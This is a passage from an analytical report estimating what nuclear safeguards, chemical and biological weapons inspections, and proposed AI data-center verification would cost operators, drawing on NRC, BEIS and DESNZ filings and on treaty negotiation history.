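For *Estimated Incremental Costs for NRC Licensees to Implement the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (1979), the laboratory sent a questionnaire to 25 licensees, some with several facilities. More than 20 supplied estimates, covering ten types of facility. Most answered by telephone after reading a list of assumptions, and they estimated the extra labor, the extra cost in dollars or both. The laboratory's staff combined the answers with their own cost analyses.

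| Cost to all eligible American licensees | Estimate in 1979 dollars |
|---|---|
| Starting up, once | $1.9 million to $7.2 million |
| Accounting and reporting, per year | $0.5 million to $1.4 million |
| Inspections, per year | $80,000 to $160,000 |

A conference paper on the same study gives $1.5 million as the upper figure for accounting, which makes little difference. Consumer prices have risen more than fourfold since then, so the yearly costs would be roughly $2.5 million to $7 million today.

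Starting up safeguards would cost a nuclear operator as much as three to five years of normal safeguards operation. A chemical company's first declaration also takes longer than later ones, but the chemical estimates include nothing comparable. A nuclear operator probably had to write new procedures and rearrange its records before it could send its first report.

The low figure for inspections depends on the study's assumption that IAEA inspections would be limited. This was reasonable for the United States, where the IAEA can choose a few plants from a list of eligible ones, but in Germany or Japan it has to cover all eligible plants. If inspectors had taken up ten times as much of operators' time as the study assumed, inspections would have cost $0.8 million to $1.6 million a year, about as much as accounting.

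Like the chemical companies in 1997, the licensees were forecasting their costs. The rule was still a proposal, so they had some reason to guess high. But the study used the companies' own estimates for each type of plant, so it is better evidence than the two mock inspections behind the 1999 chemical forecast.

### The hours in American filings

The NRC, like BIS, has to estimate the burden of its rules when it asks to renew them. NRC's *Final Summary of Information Collection Request* (2002) cut the estimate for Part 75 from 4,848 hours a year to 2,400, after officials looked at how many responses they had received over three years. NRC's *Summary of Information Collection Request* (2005) raised it to 2,800 hours, or 400 for each licensee that kept accounts for the IAEA.

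NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations* (2026) gives a current estimate of 4,026 hours. The IAEA has selected only 4 of the 256 eligible licensees, and the commission expects a fifth. Its estimate includes 780 hours a year for each of them for material accounting and 12 for design information. The hours per licensee have nearly doubled since 2005. The 2026 filing compares its estimate only with the one from 2022, so it doesn't explain the rise.

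The filing also states that the burden has not changed since 2022, although its table shows an increase from 3,234 hours. A late edit probably caused the discrepancy. NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations* counted four licensees and arrived at the old total. The final version added the fifth, whose 792 hours account for the whole increase, but kept the statement that the burden had not changed.

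The commission values operators' time at $317 an hour, for a total of $1,276,242 a year. But $317 is the hourly rate it charges for its own professional staff. At the rate BIS uses, the total would be about $228,000, and each selected plant would spend about $45,000 instead of $251,000.

Chemical declarations, reports and notices take an average of 5.7 hours each, according to BIS's 2025 filing. A nuclear plant under IAEA safeguards spends about 140 times as long on its accounts and design information.

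The 4,026 hours exclude time spent on the standard forms for reporting transfers, balances and inventories, which come under other approvals. They also exclude the roughly 180 reports that about 30 licensees file under the Additional Protocol, for the same reason. The filing includes no time for hosting inspectors, although the rule requires licensees to admit them. BIS assigns three-quarters of its total to inspections, so comparing the two agencies' totals would mean comparing one industry's bookkeeping with another's inspections.

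For the 2026 renewal, the commission contacted three fuel fabrication plants, run by Westinghouse, Framatome and Global Nuclear Fuel, and Urenco's enrichment plant in New Mexico. These are probably the four plants under safeguards. None commented, but as with the chemical companies, their silence is little evidence for or against the estimate.

### What Britain's new rules cost

Until the end of 2020, Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, applied safeguards to Britain's nuclear operators under its Regulation 302/2005 and worked jointly with the IAEA. Euratom required more frequent reports and inspections than the IAEA did. When Britain left Euratom, the government promised to match its coverage and made ONR responsible for safeguards.

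*Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018), an assessment by the government's business department, BEIS, forecast that operators would together spend £500,000 to £800,000 on the change and then £60,000 to £100,000 a year. BEIS scaled up cost data from operators responsible for about 80 percent of safeguards activity to cover the whole industry. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) would pay much more, about £28 million to prepare and then £8.6 million to £10.5 million a year. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's cost estimates, noted that nearly all the transition costs fell on ONR.

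The main new duty for operators was to produce an accountancy and control plan, which describes how a site tracks its nuclear material. BEIS expected this to cost little because operators already had written procedures for much of what the plan would cover.

Five years later, *Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2023), by the energy department, DESNZ, compared the forecast with costs the main operators reported in a questionnaire. Most of those that gave a figure put their costs at £400,000 to £900,000 each over the first two and a half years, or £160,000 to £360,000 a year. BEIS's forecast for the same period comes to between £650,000 and £1.05 million for all operators together, so a single operator at the top of the reported range spent nearly as much as the upper forecast for the whole industry.

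The sample was small. DESNZ reports results such as 33, 44, 55 and 66 percent, which would fit nine respondents, and ONR may have been one of them. The amounts also probably include different things, because ONR began charging operators for safeguards work in April 2022, partway through the period, and DESNZ could not separate these fees from the other costs. BEIS had left the possible fees out of its forecast. If they recovered just over half of ONR's lower estimate of its running costs, operators would pay about £4.3 million a year, more than forty times what BEIS expected the rules to cost them.

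The control plans also took more work than BEIS had expected. Operators complained that ONR asked for too much detail and that the plans seemed to cover more than the government had said they would. Some had moved money from other programmes to pay for the new duties. An earlier review of ONR had found that newer inspectors sometimes treated its guidance as a checklist instead of adapting it to the site. These costs are hard to forecast because they depend on how the regulator applies the rules.

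DESNZ proposed dropping several requirements but also asked for some information sooner. Operators would have to give at least 15 days' notice of an export instead of 7, and 9 days' notice of an import instead of 4. They would have to report changes to a facility's technical features within 15 days instead of 30. These changes would add little paperwork but give operators less freedom to rearrange a shipment at the last minute.

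Smaller holders of nuclear material, such as schools and hospitals that keep small amounts for teaching or medicine, had costs too. BEIS estimated that reading and understanding the rules would cost them between £190,000 and £1.2 million in total, possibly more than the nuclear operators would spend on the whole transition. Kearns had warned American senators of the same problem at small manufacturers.

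#### Two sets of inspectors

Euratom's extra requirements account for part of what European operators spend on safeguards. An earlier British estimate, which the Regulatory Policy Committee reviewed, put the combined annual cost to the regulator and operators at £9.5 million under one option and £7.0 million under another. The cheaper option probably met only the IAEA's standards, which BEIS said would cost less because inspections would be less frequent and less rigorous. If so, matching Euratom's standards would add about £2.5 million a year, though the estimate doesn't show how much of this would fall on companies.

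Where Euratom also inspects, a cut in the IAEA's inspection effort may not reduce the work for operators. Dougherty and colleagues reported that new working arrangements with Euratom might halve the IAEA's effort in Euratom countries. But if a Euratom inspector does the work instead, the plant still has to provide an escort and open its records. Operators save time only if the two bodies visit together or stop repeating each other's checks.

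#### What operators get in return

DESNZ asked operators what economic benefit the new safeguards rules had brought them, and none identified one. BEIS had concluded that without safeguards British companies would be unable to import nuclear fuel or the equipment they needed, and that existing power stations would stop generating once their stocks ran out. These findings are consistent because the rules preserved trade that operators already had, so their accounts would show the cost and no new income. An operator deciding whether safeguards are worth paying for should compare their cost with the loss of its business.

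### What operators would do anyway

These estimates use different baselines. The 1979 study estimated what the IAEA agreement would add to American rules, and BEIS estimated what the new British rules would add to Euratom's. BEIS's £60,000 to £100,000 a year therefore leaves out the cost of nearly everything British operators were already doing for safeguards. The NRC gives total hours and doesn't say how many a plant would spend without the IAEA.

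| Estimate | What it covers | Compared with | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1979 | Accounting, reporting and limited inspection at all eligible licensees | Domestic rules | $0.6 million to $1.6 million |
| United States, 2026 | Mainly accounting records at five selected licensees | No stated baseline | 4,026 hours |
| Britain, 2018 forecast | All operators, after the transition | Euratom's rules | £60,000 to £100,000 |
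| Britain, 2023 survey | One operator, including the transition and possibly fees | No stated baseline | £160,000 to £360,000 |

Even without a treaty, a nuclear company would measure much of its material. Customers pay for fuel according to its weight and enrichment. Safety staff need to know where enriched uranium and plutonium are, because too much in one place can start a chain reaction. The material is also valuable. At $2,500 a kilogram, a plausible price for enriched uranium, the 0.1 ton missing in the earlier fuel-plant example would be worth $250,000, and the company would look for it without prompting from the IAEA.

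Safeguards also require operators to put these measurements into a set format, meet deadlines, explain differences and show the evidence to outsiders. They probably add the most work where the material has no commercial value. British operators, for example, have to keep stock lists and accounting records for nuclear waste.

The United States has 252 eligible but unselected licensees that keep their accounts under domestic rules alone. Officials could measure how much recordkeeping time IAEA safeguards add by comparing the hours at a selected fuel plant with those at a similar plant outside the safeguards. Without such a comparison, the 780 hours are best read as an upper limit on the time added.

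### When counting stops production

A plant may have to stop for a physical inventory because staff can't measure material accurately while it is moving through the equipment, even though the safeguards rules don't directly require most plants to shut down. The cost of the inventory therefore depends on whether the plant would have stopped then anyway.

Inspectors see a light-water reactor's core during refuelling, a shutdown that the power company plans months ahead and uses for most of its maintenance. Inspectors add no downtime if they finish on schedule, but delaying the restart quickly becomes expensive. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth $1.2 million at $50 each. One lost day would cost more than the 1979 study's inflation-adjusted estimate of what the whole American industry would spend on inspections in a year.

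Uranium is harder to count at a fuel fabrication plant because it is spread among hoppers, furnaces, grinders and scrap containers. To count it, staff stop feeding the production line, clear out the equipment and weigh what they find. The long yearly inspection in the Brookhaven figures is consistent with this procedure. If the count closes a plant for a week when it would have closed for maintenance anyway, safeguards add only the labor of counting. If customers can wait or buy from stock, the plant loses some efficiency but few sales. Only a plant with more orders than it can fill loses a week's profit.

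Centrifuges run for years, and operators avoid stopping them because restarting is slow and can damage the machines. Operators can take an inventory without a shutdown by weighing the cylinders that hold nearly all the uranium and estimating the small amount of gas inside the machines. Monthly visits and the question of what inspectors may see in the centrifuge halls are more of a nuisance than the inventory.

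A reprocessing plant has to flush its tanks and pipes to measure the plutonium left in them. Fishbone and Sanborn assumed that such a plant runs 200 days a year, which leaves plenty of time for a yearly count between production campaigns. Inspectors also make 11 interim checks a year, at 25 person-days each. These are more awkward because the operator can't empty the plant every month, so it has to estimate how much plutonium is still in the process and be able to defend the figure.

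Scheduling can reduce these costs for both sides. Cooley and colleagues describe an operator that organized its work at three facilities so that one team could carry out the interim inspections at all of them. They don't report what the operator saved or what the rearrangement cost it. They note that nobody seems to have systematically recorded such savings, even though the IAEA's model agreement requires safeguards to be compatible with the "economic and safe conduct" of nuclear work.

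### Equipment that stays on site

The IAEA normally buys and maintains its own cameras, seals and detectors. Governments pay for much of their development. Cooley and colleagues report that the IAEA has support programmes with 20 member states and the European Commission. The operator provides the space, electricity, lighting and cable routes, and its staff escort the technicians who service the equipment.

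The operator and the IAEA both bear the costs of installing safeguards equipment, according to Shea's *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT* (2006), and the state sometimes bills the IAEA for installation. Shea added that an operator may pass its share on to customers. This is easier for a power company that can include the cost in its electricity prices than for a fuel maker competing with plants the IAEA doesn't inspect.

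A failure of safeguards equipment can cost the operator more than the equipment did. If a camera stops or a seal breaks, the IAEA can no longer be sure that nobody has touched the material, and inspectors may have to check it again. At a fuel fabrication plant, that could mean repeating part of an inspection that takes 60 person-days and having staff bring out containers they had already put away. The IAEA pays for extra measurements that its inspectors request, but not necessarily for the interruption to the plant's work.

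#### What remote data can replace

Dougherty and colleagues thought that remote monitoring could save some inspection effort at spent-fuel ponds and perhaps at reactors. Remote monitoring is easiest there because the fuel consists of large items that rarely move. A camera can show that nobody has moved an assembly, but it can't measure how much plutonium is dissolved in a tank. A light-water reactor that replaced all its interim checks with remote data would still need 5 of its 9 inspection days for the yearly inventory.

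The IAEA stands to gain more than the operator does from replacing interim visits with a data link. Suppose a reactor's staff spend four working days on each of four interim visits, including preparation. At BIS's wage rate, dropping all four visits would save the operator about $7,200 a year. If its share of maintaining and securing the link cost more than that, it would be better off keeping the visits. Dougherty and colleagues put the IAEA's own cost at about $8,000 per inspector-day in 1993, so at one inspector-day per visit, dropping the four would be worth about $32,000 to the agency. Their figure is a crude average that includes overhead, but the gap is wide enough that an operator might reasonably ask the IAEA to pay for the link.

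Better instruments have not clearly made safeguards cheaper overall. Cooley and colleagues report that the IAEA's regular safeguards spending rose from €110.2 million in 2010 to €142.9 million in 2019, while the nuclear material under safeguards grew from 172,200 to 216,400 significant quantities. Spending per significant quantity therefore rose from about €640 to €660, before adjusting for inflation. Cooley and colleagues conclude that improved equipment doesn't seem to have had a significant effect on efficiency. The IAEA's budget doesn't include operators' own hours, so these figures reveal little about operators' costs, but they do suggest that operators should be cautious about promises that new equipment will pay for itself.

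### Designing safeguards into a plant

Equipment for inspectors can include an entire laboratory, as it does at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant. The plant is designed to process 800 tons of spent fuel a year, which at about 1 percent plutonium would yield roughly the 8,000 kilograms in the earlier example. The on-site laboratory analyses safeguards samples. According to Cooley and colleagues, it produces results faster and greatly reduces the number of radioactive samples sent by air, a practice that had drawn public criticism.

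The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, benefits because it can investigate a discrepancy while the material is still in the plant and avoids some of the trouble of shipping plutonium samples. But Cooley and colleagues don't report how the laboratory's cost is divided among the operator, the Japanese government and the IAEA. Rokkasho is good evidence that a large bulk plant may need a permanent inspection facility, but it doesn't show how much the company pays for one.

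The Brookhaven figures show more clearly how much a plant's design affects inspection effort. Fishbone and Sanborn allow 735 person-days of inspection a year for an older plant that makes plutonium fuel, and 390 for a very modern, highly automated one. The yearly inventory takes 60 days at both, but interim checks fall from 275 days to 165, and flow checks from 400 to 165. If each inspector needs one escort, the modern plant saves 345 staff-days a year, or about $156,000 at BIS's rate. The company probably automated mainly to protect workers from radiation and cut labor, so it may have paid nothing extra for the easier inspections.

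Shea proposed making this planning part of the sale of a plant. A company exporting a reactor or fuel plant would plan the inspection equipment with the buyer and the IAEA, supply it and include it in the price. The buyer would still pay for it, but would know the amount before signing the contract. A vendor selling several identical plants could spread the design work among them.

He also wanted to connect the safeguards equipment to the plant's controls so that an anomalous reading would shut the plant down. At the electricity price used above, a false alarm that shut down a 1,000-megawatt reactor for one day would cost the operator $1.2 million in lost sales. A company would have good reason to accept built-in cameras but refuse this connection, unless the IAEA agreed to compensate it for false alarms.

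The argument for planning safeguards early depends mostly on how expensive it is to change a nuclear plant late in construction. Shea gave no figure for a safeguards retrofit. Findlay (2025), in *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"*, reports that the two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost $35 billion to build and finance and were seven years late. At 5 percent interest, financing $35 billion for an unfinished plant would cost a company almost $5 million for each day of delay. A one-day delay caused by a missing cable route for a camera would probably cost much more than the camera.

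New types of reactor make safeguards harder to plan for. Findlay expects that small reactors with conventional designs may be easier to safeguard, while new fuels and reactor types may need new ways of monitoring and accounting for nuclear material. The first company to build a new type may have to commit to a layout before the IAEA has decided what safeguards equipment it needs. Later buyers of the same design would benefit from what the first company learned, so that company has a reasonable case for asking its government or the IAEA to share the cost.

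## Trade secrets as a cost of inspection

Companies have often feared inspectors learning their trade secrets more than losing staff hours to an inspection. The cost of a revealed secret is much harder to estimate than the cost of a day's delay, which a nuclear operator can calculate.

In a 1999 law, Congress described a single bacterial strain as a large part of a drug company's investment and put the potential loss from an arms-control visit in the billions of dollars, according to a summary printed with Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues' *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (2000). If a strain were worth $1 billion and one inspection in 100,000 led to its loss, the average cost would be $10,000 per inspection, about what American chemical companies report spending to host one. At one inspection in 1,000, the average cost would be $1 million. Nobody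 knows which rate is closer to the truth, so a company can't rule out that the loss of trade secrets is its largest cost.

The loss of a trade secret would probably never appear in the cost reports that companies send to BIS. Companies have to file within 90 days of an inspection, and a competitor might take years to bring a copied product to market. Even then, the company would have to work out whether the competitor had learned the method from an inspector, a former employee, a patent or its own research. The reports may include the cost of protecting secrets, because staff can record the hours they spend covering equipment.

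### Access to centrifuge halls

For more than a decade, fear of disclosure delayed agreement on how to inspect centrifuge enrichment plants. The design of the centrifuges is valuable to competitors. It would also help a country make uranium for weapons, so governments wanted to keep it secret as well.

Inspectors who stay outside the cascade halls can weigh and sample the uranium that enters and leaves a plant, but they can't tell whether the operator has brought in undeclared uranium or changed the piping to enrich it further. PNNL, the American laboratory that made the 1979 cost estimates, interviewed a former IAEA official for *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*. The official recalls that staff at the Dutch plant at Almelo turned inspectors away when they asked to enter, leaving the IAEA unable to give the assurances it was supposed to provide.

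In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia) set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom to solve this problem. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran a joint enrichment business but disagreed among themselves. Walker (2017) used government documents to show in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would settle the inspection terms for Almelo without them.

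On 4 February 1983 the project agreed on an approach called limited-frequency unannounced access. Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, describes the aim as effective inspection that also protects sensitive information and keeps the operator's burden low. Limiting visits to the cascade halls restricts what inspectors can learn, and making the visits unannounced makes it harder for an operator to hide a forbidden arrangement.

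Operators generally have about two hours to let inspectors into the hall. That is long enough to cover a sensitive part or clear a screen, but much too short to rebuild the piping of a cascade. The operator of a medium-sized plant can expect between 4 and 12 of these visits a year, in addition to scheduled inspections elsewhere on the site. Inspectors walk along an agreed route and look for pipes, valves or feeding equipment that don't match the declared layout. They can also measure gamma rays through the wall of a pipe to check that the gas inside is not highly enriched, without seeing the inside of a centrifuge.

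According to the conference paper *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the project also concluded that the same approach should apply to every country with the technology, which meant that no operator would have to reveal more than its competitors did. West Germany and Japan had wanted the same assurance when they negotiated the nuclear ceilings in 1970.

The visits cost the operator fairly little. If four employees spent a full day on each of 12 visits, they would use 384 hours, worth about $21,700 at BIS's wage rate. Staying ready could cost more. Paying one trained escort a tenth of that rate to be on call all year would cost about $49,500, even if no inspector came. An escort who was already on shift would cost much less. The operator also has to keep spare parts, open machines and drawings away from the inspection route, which can restrict maintenance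 on days when nobody visits.

Walker thinks the careful compromise was worth more than a quick Dutch agreement would have been, partly because the three-country partnership itself helped prevent the technology from spreading. The compromise let the IAEA into the halls while giving operators a predictable limit on exposure.

### The drug industry and the biological weapons protocol

Negotiators failed to reach a similar compromise for the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons but has no inspections. In the mid-1990s its members began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement that would have required countries to declare certain facilities and open them to international teams. Their mandate, which Dando quotes, required them to protect "sensitive commercial proprietary information".

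The draft provided for investigations of suspected violations and for two kinds of visit that required no accusation. Transparency visits would go to declared sites chosen at random, and clarification visits would settle questions about a country's declarations.

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main association of American drug makers, accepted declarations and investigations but opposed the visits because it did not think their value outweighed the risk to companies' secrets and reputations. It wanted due process and a presumption of innocence, and worried about expensive new rules.

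#### Why biology was harder than chemistry

Roger Majak, the Commerce Department official in charge of chemical inspections, supported much of the industry's reasoning at a September 2000 hearing (House Committee on Government Reform, *The Biological Weapon Convention*, 2001). He said chemical companies had published a lot about how they made their products. Their remaining secrets often lay in one catalyst or technique, which they could keep from inspectors fairly easily. Drug companies had published much less, and their secret could be the genetic material of the organism itself.

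Chemical inspectors can compare what enters a plant with what leaves it. Majak said this doesn't work in biology because microorganisms grow and change. Inspectors would be tempted to take samples instead, but anyone with a living sample could grow more of it, so he considered routine biological sampling "out of the question".

He also feared false alarms. Breweries and bakeries use the same kinds of equipment as a weapons program, so inspectors might suspect an innocent company. Meanwhile, a company making weapons could sterilize a modern plant within hours. Industry officials also told Seachrist, a reporter for the biotechnology news service BioWorld, that a company could flush its system with bleach before a scheduled visit, so inspections would put honest companies at risk without helping to catch anyone.

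#### Two early visits

Drug companies had little experience with foreign inspectors. In February 1994, Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under a separate arrangement among Russia, Britain and the United States. The State Department organized the visit poorly, and the experience made the industry more wary of inspections.

In October 1995 the Defense Department held a trial visit at an American vaccine plant. Susan Koch, a senior official there, told the House subcommittee that it had shown the "unique challenges" of advanced biological technology with civil and military uses. She did not say that the visitors had learned any secrets, nor did she say what the visit had cost the plant. Congress ordered more trials in 1999, but the Defense Department was still planning the first of them when she testified, so neither side could point to much American experience.

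#### The reply from the protocol's supporters

The Federation of American Scientists, a group that works on arms control, considered the visits essential. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, argued that companies would face a lighter burden than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Declarations would cover only the most relevant facilities and would not include commercial secrets. Surveys suggested that Canada had 30 to 50 such facilities, Italy had 40, and the five Nordic countries had 50 combined.

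One analysis assumed that 3.6 percent of 2,500 declared facilities worldwide would receive a transparency visit each year. That would mean 90 visits a year, or one per facility about every 28 years. According to the same analysis, people had predicted that chemical inspections would do similar damage to innocent companies, but this had not happened.

The supporters were right that most companies would rarely see an inspector. Rare visits reduce the risk of losing a trade secret but don't eliminate it, because one visit would be enough. A ban on sampling during these visits would reduce the risk much further.

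Supporters also answered the bleach argument. In an article from the Arms Control Association, Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA official, argued that a country would ideally hide a weapons program in a commercial plant. If it had to declare the plant, it would move the work to a secret site, where the program would be harder to run, rather than risk a visit that might arouse suspicion. If he is right, the visits could succeed without ever catching a violator, but companies would still have to host them.

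#### How much company secrets mattered in 2001

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, announced that the United States could not support the protocol. More than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had backed the draft as the basis for an agreement. Mahley told the other delegations that the draft would not improve verification and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk", according to the State Department (2001).

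Business secrets were an official reason for the decision, but probably not the decisive one. Mahley said the United States could not accept the text "even with changes", so better protection for companies would not have changed the decision. He argued mainly that inspections could not achieve their purpose, because thousands or even tens of thousands of American facilities could be relevant. Lacey (2001), another State Department official, had told Congress two weeks earlier that the convention was inherently difficult to verify. The government also wanted to protect its biodefense research and export controls.

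The cost of companies' staff time seems to have mattered even less. Mahley's ten-page statement had no section on it, although he said that visits could damage innocent facilities. In September 2000 he had told the House subcommittee that the American negotiating position would protect companies' information without an excessive burden. He was describing what the United States wanted rather than the final text, and a new administration took office between that testimony and the statement.

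Industry may have had more influence while governments were still writing the text. Some scholars argue that drug companies' demands for managed access weakened the proposed inspections, which made American officials doubt that they would work. The same scholars blame the government for the rejection, because any industry will try to limit regulation. Pearson and his coauthors add that American negotiators had themselves reduced the number of facilities that countries would have to declare.

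### What protection costs

Companies can protect their secrets in several ways, but each has a price for the company, the inspectors or both.

#### Managed access

The draft biological protocol, like the CWC, let the host country restrict access to protect secrets but required it to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in another way. PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists agreed that site managers at private plants, not officials, should decide what to restrict, subject to the Constitution and national security. Klotz and colleagues argued that managers know best which information is confidential and what they could show instead.

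This gives companies more control but also more work. If five employees spent two days covering equipment and preparing alternative documents, their time would cost about $4,500 at BIS's rate. That is more than a third of the $11,928 that the 2025 filing gives as a company's average cost for an American chemical inspection. Stopping a process to hide it could cost far more.

A company may also have to train anyone whom inspectors might meet, because physical covers do not control what people say. Mahley told the subcommittee that asking questions on site makes it more likely that someone with a cover story will let something slip. Questions also make an honest engineer more likely to reveal a production method by accident.

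Protecting trade secrets also weakens verification. A critic writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argued that a country with a weapons program would declare the incriminating rooms and papers confidential. Alternative evidence reduces this problem, but an inspector who sees a summary instead of the original record has to trust whoever wrote it.

#### Analysis on site

Analyzing CWC samples at the plant normally keeps them out of foreign laboratories, but it does not remove Bailey's worry about residue in the instruments. She estimated that buying the affected parts would cost $15,000, which is more than the average cost American companies now report for an entire inspection.

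On-site analysis offers less protection for biological products because a few surviving cells can be enough to grow a strain. Inspectors could test for a particular dangerous agent and then destroy the sample. They would learn little else about the company's product, but they would also miss any agent the test was not designed to find.

American negotiators were open to sampling in some situations. In February 2001 they proposed wording on sampling and identification for investigations, which require evidence of a violation. A company might reasonably accept more risk to its secrets when answering a specific accusation than during a random visit.

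#### Secrecy duties

Secrecy rules for inspectors cost companies almost nothing. The OPCW has to investigate alleged breaches of confidentiality and can punish its staff. Governments can refuse particular inspectors. According to Brock, the United States had blocked Cuban and Iranian nationals by 2000. American officials who deliberately reveal a company's secrets can be fined or imprisoned, and the public can't get the information through a freedom-of-information request.

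The IAEA has a similar duty. Its Additional Protocol with Britain, published in the UK treaty series in 2024, refers to the need to take "every precaution" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets.

These rules help most when someone notices a breach. Former OPCW inspectors' secrecy agreements are also limited to five years, which is short because a production method can stay valuable for decades. Klotz and colleagues wanted companies to be able to comment on proposed inspectors, which would let them object to someone with ties to a competitor. They also proposed confidentiality agreements on standard commercial terms, which would not cover information that was already public or that an inspector could prove they already had.

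#### Claims for loss

Compensation helps only if a company can show what it lost and how. Suppose a company has a one in ten chance of noticing a theft and then a one in five chance of proving that an inspector was responsible. Even if proven claims were compensated in full, it would recover on average 2 percent of its losses, or $1 million of a $50 million loss. This is why companies would rather keep a secret out of inspectors' sight than rely on a claim afterwards.

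### Whether inspectors have leaked secrets

The early official accounts document no trade secrets lost through inspections. Koch testified that Defense Department sites had hosted 270 separate activities under the CWC by the end of August 2000 and that, to the department's knowledge, none had disclosed sensitive information. Majak said that in ten inspections of commercial plants, officials had not had to force any company to reveal something it wanted to withhold. The first seven companies inspected also believed they had protected their secrets.

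This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Suppose each visit has the same chance, p, of causing a leak, and that someone always notices. The chance of n visits without a leak is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For 270 visits, this falls below 5 percent once p is higher than about 1.1 percent, so a higher rate is unlikely. For ten visits without a leak, p could be as high as 26 percent by the same test. If people noticed only one leak in ten, 270 visits with no noticed leak would be compatible with a leak rate of about 11 percent.

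The larger number is also weak evidence about private companies, because most of the activities took place at sites that had military secrets to protect but few commercial ones. Of the 270 activities, 160 were rotations of monitors at plants that destroyed chemical weapons, and most of the others were inspections of former weapons factories and stockpiles.

In the best-known theft of nuclear technology, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs from the program behind the Almelo plant to Pakistan in the 1970s. No IAEA inspector was involved. The case shows that employees and suppliers can seriously endanger a company's secrets. It does not show that inspectors are safe, but it suggests that keeping them out would have left a more important route for theft open.

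Better evidence on chemical companies should exist in the United States, because Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires the President's annual report on CWC inspections to identify anyone who claims to have lost trade secrets and to describe the circumstances and the government's response. The report must also describe possible industrial espionage and misconduct by inspectors. A count of these claims over more than two decades would be much more informative than testimony from the first few months. It would still miss thefts that companies never noticed, and perhaps some that they preferred not to admit to their customers and competitors.

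## What inspections could cost data-center operators

No treaty sends inspectors into data centers, so any figure for what inspections would cost operators is an estimate. The relevant data centers hold thousands of accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models. Operators link these chips into clusters that can work on a single job. Some operators develop AI models themselves, and others rent their clusters to companies that do.

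None of the reported terms from the autumn 2026 talks between the United States and China involves a visit to a company's site. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Super intelligence is the Trump administration's term for AI. In mid-November a planned mechanism for warning each other about serious AI incidents was still not working (VOA, 2026, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military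 AI*).

An incident channel would still create some paperwork for companies. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home.

### What the proposals ask for

Researchers have been proposing inspections for several years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. The table lists the measures that would require the most work from operators.

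| Measure | Proposals that include it | Main cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | 7 of 8 | Hosting |
| Challenge inspections | 6 of 8 | Hosting, possibly at short notice |
| Tamper-proof cameras | 5 of 8 | Installed equipment |
| Reports on how computing is used | 5 of 8 | Declarations |
| Monitoring devices outside the chips | 4 of 8 | Installed equipment |
| Official approval before a training run | 4 of 8 | Delay |
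| Re-running part of the declared work | 3 of 8 | Computing time |

The strictest version would put every accelerator in a monitored facility where inspectors had continuous physical access. If inspectors could not establish what some of the hardware was doing, the operator would have to switch that hardware off or, as a last resort, close the whole site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient to prevent violations. They studied only technical feasibility, not commercial frictions, so their judgment does not account for the operator's losses.

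#### Declarations

Operators already have much of the data for a declaration. Companies that rent out computing record, for commercial reasons, the type of chip, the hours used, the power drawn and the network traffic, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If inspectors accepted these records, a declaration might take hours rather than weeks. But billing records do not show what a customer computed, so a treaty that restricted certain kinds of training would require more information.

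The number of companies affected depends on the threshold. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), would cover clusters with the power of thousands of high-end chips, and suggest a threshold of hundreds of thousands may be practical. A rule covering every data center above 5 megawatts would reach hundreds or thousands of sites. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), object that most of these sites have no AI chips, since more than 80 percent of data-center power goes to other work. Operators of sites without AI chips would still have to find out whether the treaty applies to them, a cost that also worried small manufacturers in 1997.

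Governments could check some declarations against satellite images without the operator's help. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two large sites with what their owners had announced and found inconsistencies. The images cost the operator nothing, but it may have to explain discrepancies, such as a building it declared finished that still has no cooling equipment.

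#### Visits and monitors

According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024), inspectors at a data center would check that its total computing power stayed below an agreed limit and examine the records of large training runs. They could make a limited number of structured visits, as under nuclear arms treaties, or stay on site permanently.

Between visits, devices would record what the cluster did. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between machines, and sensors that measure power use, for example. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a fingerprint of everything entering or leaving the data center. If the inspecting body later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic, so it would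 need to keep enough of its inputs and outputs to reproduce the fingerprints.

#### Re-running past work

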